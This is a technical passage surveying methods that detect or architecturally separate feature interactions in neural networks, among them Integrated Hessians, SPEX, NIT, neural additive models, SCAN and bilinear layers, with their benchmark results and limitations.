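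To test the method, Janizek and colleagues generated data with ten features and a target made of 20 randomly chosen pairwise interactions. They ranked the interactions with several methods, multiplied the top-ranked terms in the target by random noise, and retrained the network. A better ranking should make the error rise faster. They repeated this for five kinds of interaction, including products and maxima. Integrated Hessians beat NID and the other heuristic methods on all five and performed about as well as much slower methods based on Shapley values. The comparison puts NID at a disadvantage because NID produces one ranking for the whole dataset, while Integrated Hessians ranks the interactions separately for each input.

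They also applied it to 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. A network trained on these data learned a negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which matched external data.

Integrated Hessians scores only pairs of features. Butler and colleagues extend the same procedure to third and higher orders, where a third-order score measures how much feature k contributed to the pairwise score Γᵢⱼ. On a function of eight features with two three-way interactions and a separate pairwise interaction, their second- and third-order scores recovered the true structure. That test used a Gaussian process, which is smooth, rather than a network with ReLU units.

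### Counting the candidates

100 input features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. If all the other features stay at the baseline, testing every pair requires 5,051 outputs: one for the baseline, 100 with a single feature changed and 4,950 with two changed. Adding the triples raises the total to 166,751, which is manageable for a small network but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

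Even then, the tests apply only while the other features stay at the baseline. In x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zero, x₁ and x₂ appear not to interact because x₃ is zero. ArchDetect, one of the methods in the comparison by Janizek and colleagues, tests each pair twice, once with the other features at their baseline values and once with them at their input values. Covering every combination of baseline and input values for 100 features would take 2¹⁰⁰ outputs.

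Shapley-based interaction indices average over these combinations. As with Shapley values, v(T) is the output when the features outside T are masked, meaning replaced by a baseline. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, define the interaction of a set S in the setting T as

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L), summed over every subset L of S

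For a pair, this is the two-feature test. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices average it over all settings T, with different weights. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, both give {1, 2} a score of 1 and {1, 3} a score of 0.

The indices disagree when the function contains interactions of a higher order than the ones they report. For x₁x₂x₃, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the scores up to pairs are:

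| Method | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faithful Shapley index | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

The whole effect belongs to the triple, so no row describes it correctly. The Shapley–Taylor index divides the effect equally among the three pairs. The faithful index chooses the scores that best predict the masked outputs, which gives the pairs positive scores and offsets them with negative scores for single features. Scores that stop at pairs therefore misrepresent a triple, just as single-feature scores misrepresent a pair. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) points out that a related index becomes an exact decomposition of the function once it includes all orders. For this function, that decomposition would give the triple a score of 1 and everything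 else zero.

Exact computation soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes the faithful index for 20 features in under ten seconds, where competing implementations failed. It still requires the model's output for all 1,048,576 combinations of those features, and each additional feature doubles that number.

### Searching for a few interactions among many

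If only a few interactions matter, a search doesn't have to test every candidate. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use this idea to find interactions among up to about 1,000 inputs of a language model, such as the words of a review. Their method works with any model because it only masks inputs and records the outputs. It writes those outputs as a Fourier transform:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), summed over all sets of features T

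Each coefficient F(T) measures how the output depends on whether an even or odd number of the features in T are present. For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1), the coefficient is ½ for the empty set, −¼ for each single feature and ¼ for {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The other nine coefficients are zero.

SPEX chooses its masks so that the coefficients are grouped into a few hundred sums. If few coefficients are large, many of the sums contain only one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain groups of features switched between present and masked. This reverses the sign of a coefficient when its set contains an odd number of the switched features. The pattern of reversals identifies the set, as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX then subtracts the interactions it has found from the sums and searches again.

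For 100 features and interactions of up to five features, this takes roughly 20,000 model outputs, although there are about 79 million candidate sets. On sentiment analysis and question answering tasks, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score features one at a time. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

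Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the model doesn't have a sparse structure. Two studies suggest that language models usually do. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's masked outputs with very little error. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports a similar concentration in 11 language models and gives conditions under which it should occur, including that the model doesn't rely on interactions of extremely high order. Both studies define interactions by logical AND and OR instead of Fourier coefficients, so their numbers don't apply directly to SPEX. In the running example, one AND interaction between x₁ and x₂ corresponds to four Fourier coefficients.

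Those four coefficients form a hierarchy, since the pair appears together with its two single features. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one feature from a top interaction, the remaining set was also among the top ones more than 80% of the time. They use this pattern by training boosted decision trees to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs, then computing the trees' Fourier coefficients. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model outputs as SPEX for equally accurate explanations.

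The trees work less well when the hierarchy is missing. In XOR, the simplest case, the only nonzero coefficient apart from the constant belongs to the pair. A tree splits on one feature at a time, and splitting on either alone doesn't improve its predictions. Simulations in *ProxySPEX* confirm that boosted trees struggle with sparse functions that lack a hierarchy. By contrast, Integrated Hessians found a strong negative interaction in Janizek and colleagues' XOR example when both features were on, while Integrated Gradients scored both features zero.

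The trees may also imitate the model imperfectly, in which case their interactions differ from the model's. ProxySHAP, a method by Thies and colleagues, computes the trees' interactions exactly, then corrects them by estimating the interactions in the remaining error from the same samples. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, previously the most accurate method with few samples, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the most accurate with many. The correction becomes noisy for higher-order interactions. For interactions among up to k of n features, it needs many more than nᵏ⁻¹ samples. With 100 features, it needs well over 100 samples for pairs and well over 10,000 for triples. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for models with fewer than 30 features.

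Some tasks don't require interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the attention heads in a language model that matter most for solving mathematics problems. A method that scored each head separately did about as well with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, and it searched the whole model instead of three layers. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its usual budget here, so the result shows only that scoring heads separately was enough to choose five of them.

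Interactions are also harder to read than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers still find complex logical interactions between words difficult to interpret. It also points out that the human annotations used to evaluate SPEX are flat lists. A match with such a list is evidence that the method found the right parts of the text, but the list doesn't show how those parts combine to produce the answer.

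## Can a network be built or trained to keep interactions apart?

Searching a trained network for interactions takes many evaluations, and the search can fail if the network never learned them or has too many. Another option is to use a network whose output is a sum of parts that each receive only a few features. Hidden units in different parts aren't connected, so they can't mix those parts' effects. The difficulty is deciding which features each part should receive.

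### Blocks with gates

A Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT) network learns during training which features to process together. Tsang and colleagues designed it after finding that ordinary networks merge the two products in x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ by the second layer. NIT starts with a dense input layer, because regularized networks tend to keep interactions separate there. Above this layer, the network splits into B blocks with no connections between them, and the output is the sum of the blocks' results.

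Each block has a gate for every feature, a number close to 0 or 1. The gate multiplies all the weights that lead from that feature into the block, so closing it cuts the feature off. The sum of a block's gates, k̂ᵢ, estimates how many features the block uses. Gradient descent can't minimize a plain count of open gates, so NIT uses a smoothed version. It adds this penalty to the loss:

max(maxᵢ k̂ᵢ − K, 0) + λ · (1/B̃) · Σᵢ k̂ᵢ

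The first term is zero as long as no block uses more than K features. The second is the average number of features per active block, scaled by λ, where B̃ is the number of active blocks.

In the running example with K = 2, a block with all four gates open exceeds the cap by 2, so the first term is 2. If one block uses x₁ and x₂ and another uses x₃ and x₄, the first term is 0 and the second is 2λ. With K = 4, a single block could use all four features without exceeding the cap, and only the second term would favor splitting them. Since that term is an average, it is the same for 20 blocks of two features as for two such blocks. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that several blocks may learn the same interaction, and suggest merging the duplicates.

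Training has two phases. In the first, the penalty closes gates until every block is within the cap and the largest block stops changing size. The second removes the penalty, freezes the gates and trains the remaining weights. Tsang and colleagues also reset the weights between phases, in case the first phase had left them in a poor local minimum. On x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, NIT kept the two products apart at every threshold.

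They then tested NIT with 20 blocks on real data. The table gives the error for hourly bicycle rentals, in standard deviations of the outcome, and the AUC for the two classification tasks, which here measures how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The medical task uses MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, to predict whether a patient will return to intensive care within 30 days.

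| Model | Bicycle rentals (error) | Return to intensive care (AUC) | Photograph of a cat or a deer (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.829 |
| NIT, lowest cap | 0.31 (K = 2) | 0.76 (K = 2) | 0.849 (K = 10) |
| NIT, middle cap | 0.26 (K = 3) | 0.76 (K = 4) | 0.858 (K = 15) |
| NIT, highest cap | 0.24 (K = 4) | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.860 (K = 20) |
| Fully connected network | 0.22 | 0.771 | 0.860 |

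For bicycle rentals, the GAM leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10% for NIT with pairs, 6% for NIT with groups of four and 5% for the fully connected network. These shares are the squares of the models' errors. In the medical task, NIT and the fully connected network differ by no more than the variation between test folds, so pairs are enough. In the image task, NIT matched the fully connected network even though its 20 blocks of at most 20 inputs can use no more than 400 of the 3,072 pixel values. A GA²M ran for several days on the images without converging.

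With K = 2, the whole medical model fits on one page, as six curves and four heat maps. Surprisingly, one heat map shows that patients with a higher SOFA score, an estimate of the risk of death, are less likely to be readmitted. Tsang and colleagues confirmed that the records contain the same pattern. One possible reason is that patients who die can't be readmitted.

A second version of NIT replaces the blocks with a gate on every weight in every layer. It estimates how many features reach each unit in the last hidden layer by multiplying the gate matrices, and it doesn't need a value for K. For bicycle rentals, its error was 0.26 with groups of up to six features, which was less accurate than the block version at K = 4 despite the larger groups.

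NIT trains one model, whereas a method that fits a separate function to every pair of features must train a number of functions that grows with the square of the number of features. But NIT's first phase slows down as features or blocks are added, and finding the best K means repeating the training for each value. Tsang and colleagues also warn that NIT isn't guaranteed to learn the correct interactions, because the loss has many local minima. Accurate predictions don't show that it has learned them, since several groupings may predict almost equally well.

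### Sending simple features straight to the output

Lu and Yang also use gates, but for a different purpose. In their network, each input to a hidden layer has a gate. The input enters the layer as usual if its gate is open, and otherwise goes directly to the final linear layer. A penalty on open gates encourages the network to send as much as possible by the direct route.

In the three-feature example, where the label depends on the signs of x₁ and x₂ and on a cutoff for x₃, the gates sent x₃ straight to the output. The other two features passed through one hidden layer, and the network dropped its second hidden layer. On handwritten digit recognition, the gates also made the second hidden layer unnecessary, and accuracy was 98.5%, compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network.

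On California house prices, the gated network had an error of 0.477, compared with 0.529 for Lu and Yang's own fully connected network. That baseline was weak, since the fully connected network in the NIT experiments reached 0.445. Only three of the 13 inputs went directly to the final layer, as did 36 of the 64 first-layer units. The final layer combined 71 numbers, most of them from units that could each depend on up to ten inputs.

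These gates separate linear effects from everything else, but they don't separate interactions from each other. A feature with a curved main effect has to enter a hidden layer even if it interacts with no other feature. In x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, all four features need a hidden layer, so all four gates stay open and the hidden units can still mix the two products.

### One small network for each effect

A simpler solution is to fix which features each part of the network receives before training. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) gives each feature its own small network and adds up the outputs. This is a GAM in which neural networks learn the curves. Gradient descent trains all the networks together. Afterwards, each curve is shifted so that its average over the training data is zero, and a single constant offsets the shifts. No hidden unit can be entangled, because none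 receives more than one feature.

Real data can contain sudden jumps, which ReLU networks tend to smooth over. Agarwal and colleagues therefore introduce a unit that multiplies its input by eʷ instead of w:

h(x) = f(eʷ · (x − b))

Raising w from 3 to 4 increases the slope from about 20 to 55, so small changes to w during training can produce a steep step. On a medical task, models with these units were about as accurate as models with ordinary ReLU units but learned much more jagged curves.

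Agarwal and colleagues call the plotted curves "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. They are, but restricting a model to main effects can make it less accurate. In the running example, where all the main effects are zero, the best possible sum of curves is the constant zero, which explains none of the variation in the output. On California house prices, the additive model's error was 14% higher than that of an ordinary deep network (0.562 and 0.492). Its curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but a curve in longitude alone must add the same amount to the prediction for every place directly north or south of those cities. In predicting deaths in intensive care, the two models scored almost the same (0.830 and 0.832).

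Adding a small network for each pair would allow pairwise interactions. The tensor product network of Park and colleagues, called ANOVA-TPNN, does this with simpler building blocks. For one feature, the building block is a smoothed step:

φ(x) = 1 − σ((x − b)/γ) + c · σ((x − b)/γ)

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, b is the position of the step and γ is its width. The function is about 1 to the left of the step and about c to the right. The model sets c so that φ averages to zero over the data. For a group of features, the building block is the product of one step per feature, and each part of the model is a weighted sum of such products.

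For x₁x₂, if both steps are at 0, then c is −1, and φ(x₁)φ(x₂) is about 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and about −1 when they differ. This is a rough approximation of x₁x₂, and adding products with steps in other places refines it. Each product averages to zero over either feature, so the pair can't include a main effect, which helps make the parts unique. Across ten random training samples of California house-price data, the parts of ANOVA-TPNN varied about half as much, relative to their size, as those of a neural additive model with pairs.

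Users can also force a curve to rise or fall. Park and colleagues predicted gender from attributes of face photographs, such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick". Without a constraint, the model could learn that these two attributes made "male" more likely. Its curves described the model exactly but were misleading about faces. A constrained version corrected the direction with similar accuracy.

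### Too many candidates to list

These designs need a list of parts before training starts. Thirty features form 435 pairs and 700 form about 245,000, and each pair needs its own network or set of building blocks. Adding all three-way interactions for 50 features would take another 19,600 networks. These designs therefore usually stop at pairs, and even pairs are too many when the input is large.

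Detecting interactions first can shorten the list. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, train an ordinary network and search it for interactions with an extension of Archipelago, the framework that includes ArchDetect. They consider a larger group only if enough of its subsets (half, in their experiments) passed a strength threshold. They then train a new additive network with one part for each selected group. To save time, they compute all the parts as one large network in which the weights between parts are zero, as in the separated network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄.

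On their MIMIC-III task, the additive network had an AUC of 0.848 with main effects only, 0.855 with pairs and 0.856 with groups of up to three or five features. The ordinary network that supplied the interactions scored lower, at 0.844. Enouen and Liu attribute results like this to a trade-off in which extra capacity helps a model fit the training data but can make it generalize worse.

Detecting interactions in one network before building another works only if the first network has learned them. Madelon, an artificial dataset, is a hard test because only 20 of its 500 features matter, and the label depends on how they interact. When Park and colleagues used Neural Interaction Detection to choose feature pairs for ANOVA-TPNN on Madelon, the model's AUC was 0.605. In a later comparison, a fully connected network also scored 0.605, while two tree-based models limited to pairs reached 0.79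 and 0.82. Useful pairs therefore existed, but a network that predicts only slightly better than chance is unlikely to have learned them.

The list can also change during training. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) use the same products of steps but learn each unit's set of features. Gradient descent can't adjust a set, so they use a random search called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The search proposes adding, deleting or swapping a feature, or creating a new unit, and accepts or rejects each proposal with a probability that depends on how well the new model fits. To reach higher orders, it can create a unit with all of an existing unit's features plus one more, keeping the original unit so that accuracy doesn't suddenly drop.

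This raised the AUC on Madelon to 0.854, compared with 0.587 for ANOVA-TPNN in the same experiment. The most important part was an interaction among four features, which a model limited to pairs can't represent. However, the search needs a good guess about which features matter, which came from a deep network or boosted trees trained beforehand. Treating all features as equally likely often worked badly when there were many. The search is also slow on large data because it has to process the whole dataset at each step.

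### SCAN: learning the groups by gradient descent

Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *SCAN*, replace the list and the random search with ordinary gradient descent. SCAN stands for Scalable Component Additive Networks. Its output is a weighted sum of T units,

f(x) = Σₜ wₜ · h(Σⱼ αⱼₜ · Bⱼₜ(xⱼ))

where h is the smooth step σ used above. Each Bⱼₜ is also a smoothed step in one feature, with four adjustable numbers: its position, its width and its values on the two sides. The selection weights αⱼₜ determine how much each feature contributes to unit t.

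The input to h is a sum of one-feature functions, so any interaction comes from h itself. For example, suppose each of two features contributes 5 when it is above its step and −20 when it is below. If both are above, the sum is 10 and h is almost 1. If either is below, the sum is −15 or less and h is almost 0. The unit then acts as a logical AND, and adding and subtracting many such units can build any pattern of rectangles, including one that approximates x₁x₂.

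**Choosing the features.** The selection weights of a unit come from a softmax, which turns a list of adjustable scores θ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(θⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(θₖ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. For four features with scores of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.38, 0.34, 0.14 and 0.14, so the unit uses all four. A temperature of 0.1 gives about 0.73 and 0.27 for the first two features and only 0.00003 for each of the others.

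A softmax never gives exactly zero, so every unit depends at least slightly on every feature during training. After training, SCAN sets every weight of 0.01 or less to zero. This can change the predictions slightly, but it leaves each unit with a definite set of features. Units with the same set form one part of the model.

**Sharing evidence between units.** If hundreds of units select features independently, some will select irrelevant ones by chance, and these errors accumulate. SCAN therefore adds a set of shared scores, divided by their own temperature, to each unit's own scores inside the softmax. A low shared score removes a feature from the whole model, while each unit's own scores determine how it combines the remaining features.

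Both temperatures start at 3, so each unit initially draws on nearly all the features. They then fall exponentially over roughly the first 60% of training. If they started low, each unit's choice of features would depend mostly on its random initial scores and would be hard to correct later. On Madelon, SCAN had an AUC of 0.656 with a fixed temperature and no shared scores. Gradually lowering the temperature raised this to 0.785, and adding the shared scores raised it to 0.895, so gradient descent could find the interactions, but only with considerable help.

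A SCAN unit still mixes the features it selects, but only those. In the running example, a unit that selects x₁ and x₂ is not entangled, while one that selects all four features is. Low temperatures discourage units that select all four but do not rule them out. As a second safeguard, SCAN splits each part after training into a constant, main effects and interactions by averaging over the features. This calculation uses the part's function, not its weights, so it can show that a part with all four features contains only two separate pairs. A part with s features requires averages for 2ˢ subsets, which is 32 for five features and about a million for 20, so the method depends on the parts being small.

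### What the theorems guarantee

Park and colleagues prove three main results about SCAN. The first is that enough units can approximate any interaction that doesn't change too abruptly. Their proof divides the range of each feature into r intervals and uses rᵈ AND units for an interaction of order d. With ten intervals, a pair of features needs 100 units and a group of five needs 100,000.

The second result concerns learning from n examples. If the true function is a sum of interactions of order at most d, and each has a bounded slope, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

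n^(−2/(2 + d))

apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can improve on this rate by more than such a factor in the worst case. The total number of inputs affects only the constant in front. With 100 times as much data, the bound falls by a factor of 10 for pairs, but only by about 3.7 for groups of five.

The third result is that the probability of selecting exactly the true set of parts approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. This result requires every combination of feature values to have some minimum probability density, which rules out features that duplicate one another.

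The last two theorems assume that training finds the weights with the lowest error on the training data. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee this, and the experiments on Madelon show how much SCAN's results depend on the temperature schedule. Tsang and colleagues' warning about local minima in NIT applies here too. Park and colleagues also note that the selection theorem would hold for any method that learns at the same rate, so the result isn't specific to separated parts.

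### How well SCAN finds the right parts

Park and colleagues tested selection on data generated from three functions, with 10 informative features and 40 noise features. They ranked the candidate parts by size and measured the ranking by AUC. SCAN's AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 for main effects, pairs and triples, the highest in every comparison. On the first function, it was 0.983 for main effects, 0.927 for pairs and 0.937 for triples.

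Another experiment with that function makes the score for triples less impressive. Without the 40 noise features, the score was only 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from random ranking, while the score for pairs was 0.73. With all 50 features there are 19,600 possible triples, but only 120 contain no noise features, so a method that only recognizes noise can rule out more than 99% of the candidates. SCAN is evidently good at finding the features that matter, but much less reliable at identifying which three interact.

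SCAN kept its units small. The true functions had interactions of up to four or five features, and the largest SCAN units used between 4.6 and 5.8 features on average. Boosted trees with a depth limit of 6 had a slightly higher error than SCAN, and their largest trees used 37 to 40 of the 50 features.

SCAN's training cost also grows slowly. The table shows the seconds per pass through 10,000 examples:

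| Features | SCAN | Neural additive model with pairs | ANOVA-TPNN with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 20.9 | 398 |
| 300 | 0.45 | out of memory | 3,718 |

The largest application used the activity of 12,502 genes to predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate a patient's breast cancer. These genes form about 78 million pairs, of which SCAN kept seven, along with 53 main effects and one triple. Its AUC on 182 patients from a separate group was 0.726, compared with 0.714 for a boosted-tree GA²M, but this difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The training data included only 306 patients, and the treatment had worked for 57 of them. The interaction between NMU and SMG5, the strongest pair, is therefore still a hypothesis for biologists to test.

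### The cost in accuracy

Whether keeping interactions apart lowers accuracy depends on which model the separated one replaces. Park and colleagues compared SCAN with the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM, a boosted-tree GA²M), a fully connected network, and XGBoost, a widely used method for boosted trees. The first four rows give errors, where lower is better, and the last gives the AUC.

| Dataset | SCAN | EBM | Fully connected network | XGBoost |
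|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.471 | 0.473 | 0.518 | 0.452 |
| Wine quality | 0.690 | 0.663 | 0.696 | 0.635 |
| Microsoft search results | 0.744 | 0.759 | 0.741 | 0.712 |
| Yahoo search results | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.768 | 0.731 |
| Madelon (AUC) | 0.895 | 0.818 | 0.605 | 0.894 |

SCAN was more accurate than the fully connected network on four of the five datasets and only slightly less accurate on the other. Its errors were 4% to 9% higher than XGBoost's on the four regression tasks. On such data, then, keeping interactions apart loses little accuracy relative to an ordinary network, but the ordinary network isn't the best alternative. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also notes that boosted trees usually outperform deep networks on tabular data, and that GAMs remain competitive there, especially when the dataset is small.

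Models with only main effects have a clearer disadvantage. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.900 for a GAM and 0.917 for the most accurate unrestricted model. It concludes that an accurate unrestricted model with explanations added afterwards can be the better choice, because the explanations lose little of what the GAM would have revealed. That conclusion applies to explanations with one curve per feature, so it doesn't settle which approach better reveals interactions.

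Most of this evidence comes from tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or income. In the cat-and-deer task, NIT matched a fully connected network on raw pixels, but the same pixel can show different things in different photographs. A reader would therefore learn little from a list of interacting pixels about what makes an animal look like a deer.

### Reading the parts

A part with more than two features is hard to plot. A part with four features at ten levels each has 10,000 values, and showing them all takes 100 heat maps of two features, one for each setting of the other two. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, a 2026 paper on additive networks that select their own features and pairs, stops at pairs because going further "will compromise interpretability".

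Even pairwise interactions can be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the heat maps of models such as EBM often have contours too irregular for an expert to check against existing knowledge. Koike restricts each pair to a single smooth hill, which may be lopsided. On six datasets, the restricted model was nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs, which suggests that much of the irregular detail wasn't needed for prediction.

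A larger part still gives the reader some information. If no part contains both x₁ and x₃, the effect of x₁ doesn't depend on x₃, and the reader can tell this without understanding the shape of any part. The parts also provide scores for groups. In the separated network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1), the group {1, 2} contributes 1 and the group {3, 4} contributes 1, which distinguishes this function from x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. If each part averages to zero over each of its features, as in ANOVA-TPNN, the parts also determine the SHAP values and show the groupings that those single-feature scores leave out.

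Interactions can still mix inside a part. For example, a NIT block with 20 pixels is a small fully connected network, and its hidden units can mix any smaller interactions among those pixels. Parts that share features are also harder to use. In NIT's medical model, the urea measurement appears in one curve and one heat map, so a reader who wants its full effect has to add the two.

Accuracy can improve even as the parts get smaller. When Park and colleagues increased the number of SCAN units on California house prices from 10 to 400, the error fell from 0.546 to 0.498, and the average number of features per unit fell from 2.3 to 1.3. Units with the same features merge into one part, so the extra units don't necessarily add parts for the reader to inspect, but they allow more detail within each part, including the kind of irregular detail that Koike wants to remove.

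## Do layers that multiply their inputs make interactions readable from the weights?

Splitting a network into separate parts restricts which features can interact. Another approach keeps every unit connected to every feature but changes what the units compute, so that interactions can be read from the weights even if the units mix them. Reading the weights of a ReLU network is unreliable because a unit's effect on the output depends on whether it is on, which can depend on every feature. If the units only add and multiply, the output is a polynomial whose coefficients can be calculated exactly from the weights.

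### The interaction matrix

The simplest such design is the bilinear layer, in which each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the features:

(w · x)(v · x)

Multiplying this out gives x₁x₂ the coefficient w₁v₂ + w₂v₁, and the same rule applies to every other pair. Adding up the units, each multiplied by its output weight, gives an output of the form

xᵀQx = Σ Qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over all i and j

where Q is a square table with one row and one column for each feature. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the interaction matrix. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same, we can replace Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ with their average without changing the output. The pair {i, j} then has the coefficient 2Qᵢⱼ.

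The squaring units in the mixed network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ are bilinear units with w = v. Each unit's matrix has 16 entries, all 1 or −1. The network combines the four matrices as Q = ⅛(A + B − C − D), and the unwanted entries cancel, which leaves

| Q | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Unlike Neural Interaction Detection, Q keeps the signs of the weights, so it shows that only the two true pairs interact, even though every unit is entangled.

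Q doesn't depend on how the computation is divided among the hidden units. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that each polynomial corresponds to exactly one symmetric table of coefficients, so two bilinear layers that compute the same function must have the same Q. Each entry also applies at every input, because the second derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ and xⱼ is 2Qᵢⱼ everywhere. In a ReLU network, we would have to repeat the two-feature test at many inputs to get similar assurance.

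Bilinear units can still be entangled. For example,

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = ½(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) + ½(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄)

and both units on the right use all four features. In the experiment by Nema and colleagues, the units of a trained bilinear layer specialized in one interaction or the other, but Q would have been just as readable if they hadn't.

Without biases, a single bilinear layer can represent only squares and pairwise products of its inputs, so it can't represent even the function x₁. Adding biases, as in (w · x + b)(v · x + c), gives it linear terms and a constant. Pearce and colleagues found that leaving out the biases did no harm on most of their tasks, and that training often fails to make good use of biases and fits quadratic terms instead.

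### Eigenvectors can mix the pairs again

Reading Q entry by entry works for a few meaningful features. A 784-pixel image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a single pair means little. Pearce and colleagues therefore summarize Q by its eigenvectors, the directions v for which Qv is just v multiplied by a number λ, the eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If each has length 1, the output becomes

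xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

This formula has no cross terms between eigenvectors, so we can add up their contributions. The terms with the largest eigenvalues give the best short approximation to Q.

But this step can bring back the mixing that Q had removed. In the running example, Q has only two different eigenvalues, ½ and −½, and each occurs twice. When an eigenvalue repeats, its eigenvectors aren't unique:

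| Eigenvalue | A separate choice | A mixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 |
| −1/2 | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 |

The mixed choice consists of the four units of the mixed network. Both choices are correct, as are infinitely many in between, and software may return any of them. A reader who looked only at the eigenvectors could conclude that all four features act together.

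Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but near ties cause almost the same problem. For 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the eigenvalues are 1, ½, −½ and −1, and the only possible eigenvectors keep the pairs apart. Suppose training instead produces 1.01x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, plus a stray term of 0.01x₁x₃. The stray term barely changes the entries of Q, but it rotates the eigenvectors by about 22.5°, halfway from keeping the pairs separate to mixing them equally.

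When eigenvalues tie, the subspace their eigenvectors span stays fixed. In the example, every choice of eigenvectors for ½ spans the plane containing (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports something similar for networks that learn a dictionary of quadratic patterns from another model's activations. Dictionaries learned under different training assumptions had no patterns in common, but the input subspaces they recovered were stable.

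Several outputs can also rule out decompositions that would fit one output alone. If a second output computes 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ from the same layer, any four squares that fit both outputs must each use only x₁ and x₂ or only x₃ and x₄. For larger collections of matrices, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which an exact decomposition into simple products is unique apart from order and scale. A single matrix never meets that condition. Finding the smallest number of products is computationally intractable in general, so researchers have to guess it.

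### Handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each digit has its own Q, and only a small fraction of its 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal stroke at the top in two different positions, and the next two matched the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors matched shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The leading eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 across training runs, where 1 means identical, so nearly equal eigenvalues didn't make them inconsistent between runs here.

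Plausible pictures are weak evidence, but two other experiments tested the eigenvectors more directly. In one, the network had to label an image "true" if it closely resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The weights gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector v computed this comparison, since (v · x)² is large when the image x strongly matches either v or its negative. Earlier researchers had worked out the same rule from an ordinary network, but they needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network for the task because their method can't be applied to the ordinary network.

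In the other experiment, they used eigenvectors to design patterns that, when added to images, made the classifier mistake other digits for a 3. They designed the patterns without running the network, and the patterns reduced accuracy far more than shuffled versions did. The eigenvectors of classifiers trained without added noise had large values at the edges of the image, where pixels are rarely on. This is a sign of overfitting, and they could exploit it with patterns confined to the edges.

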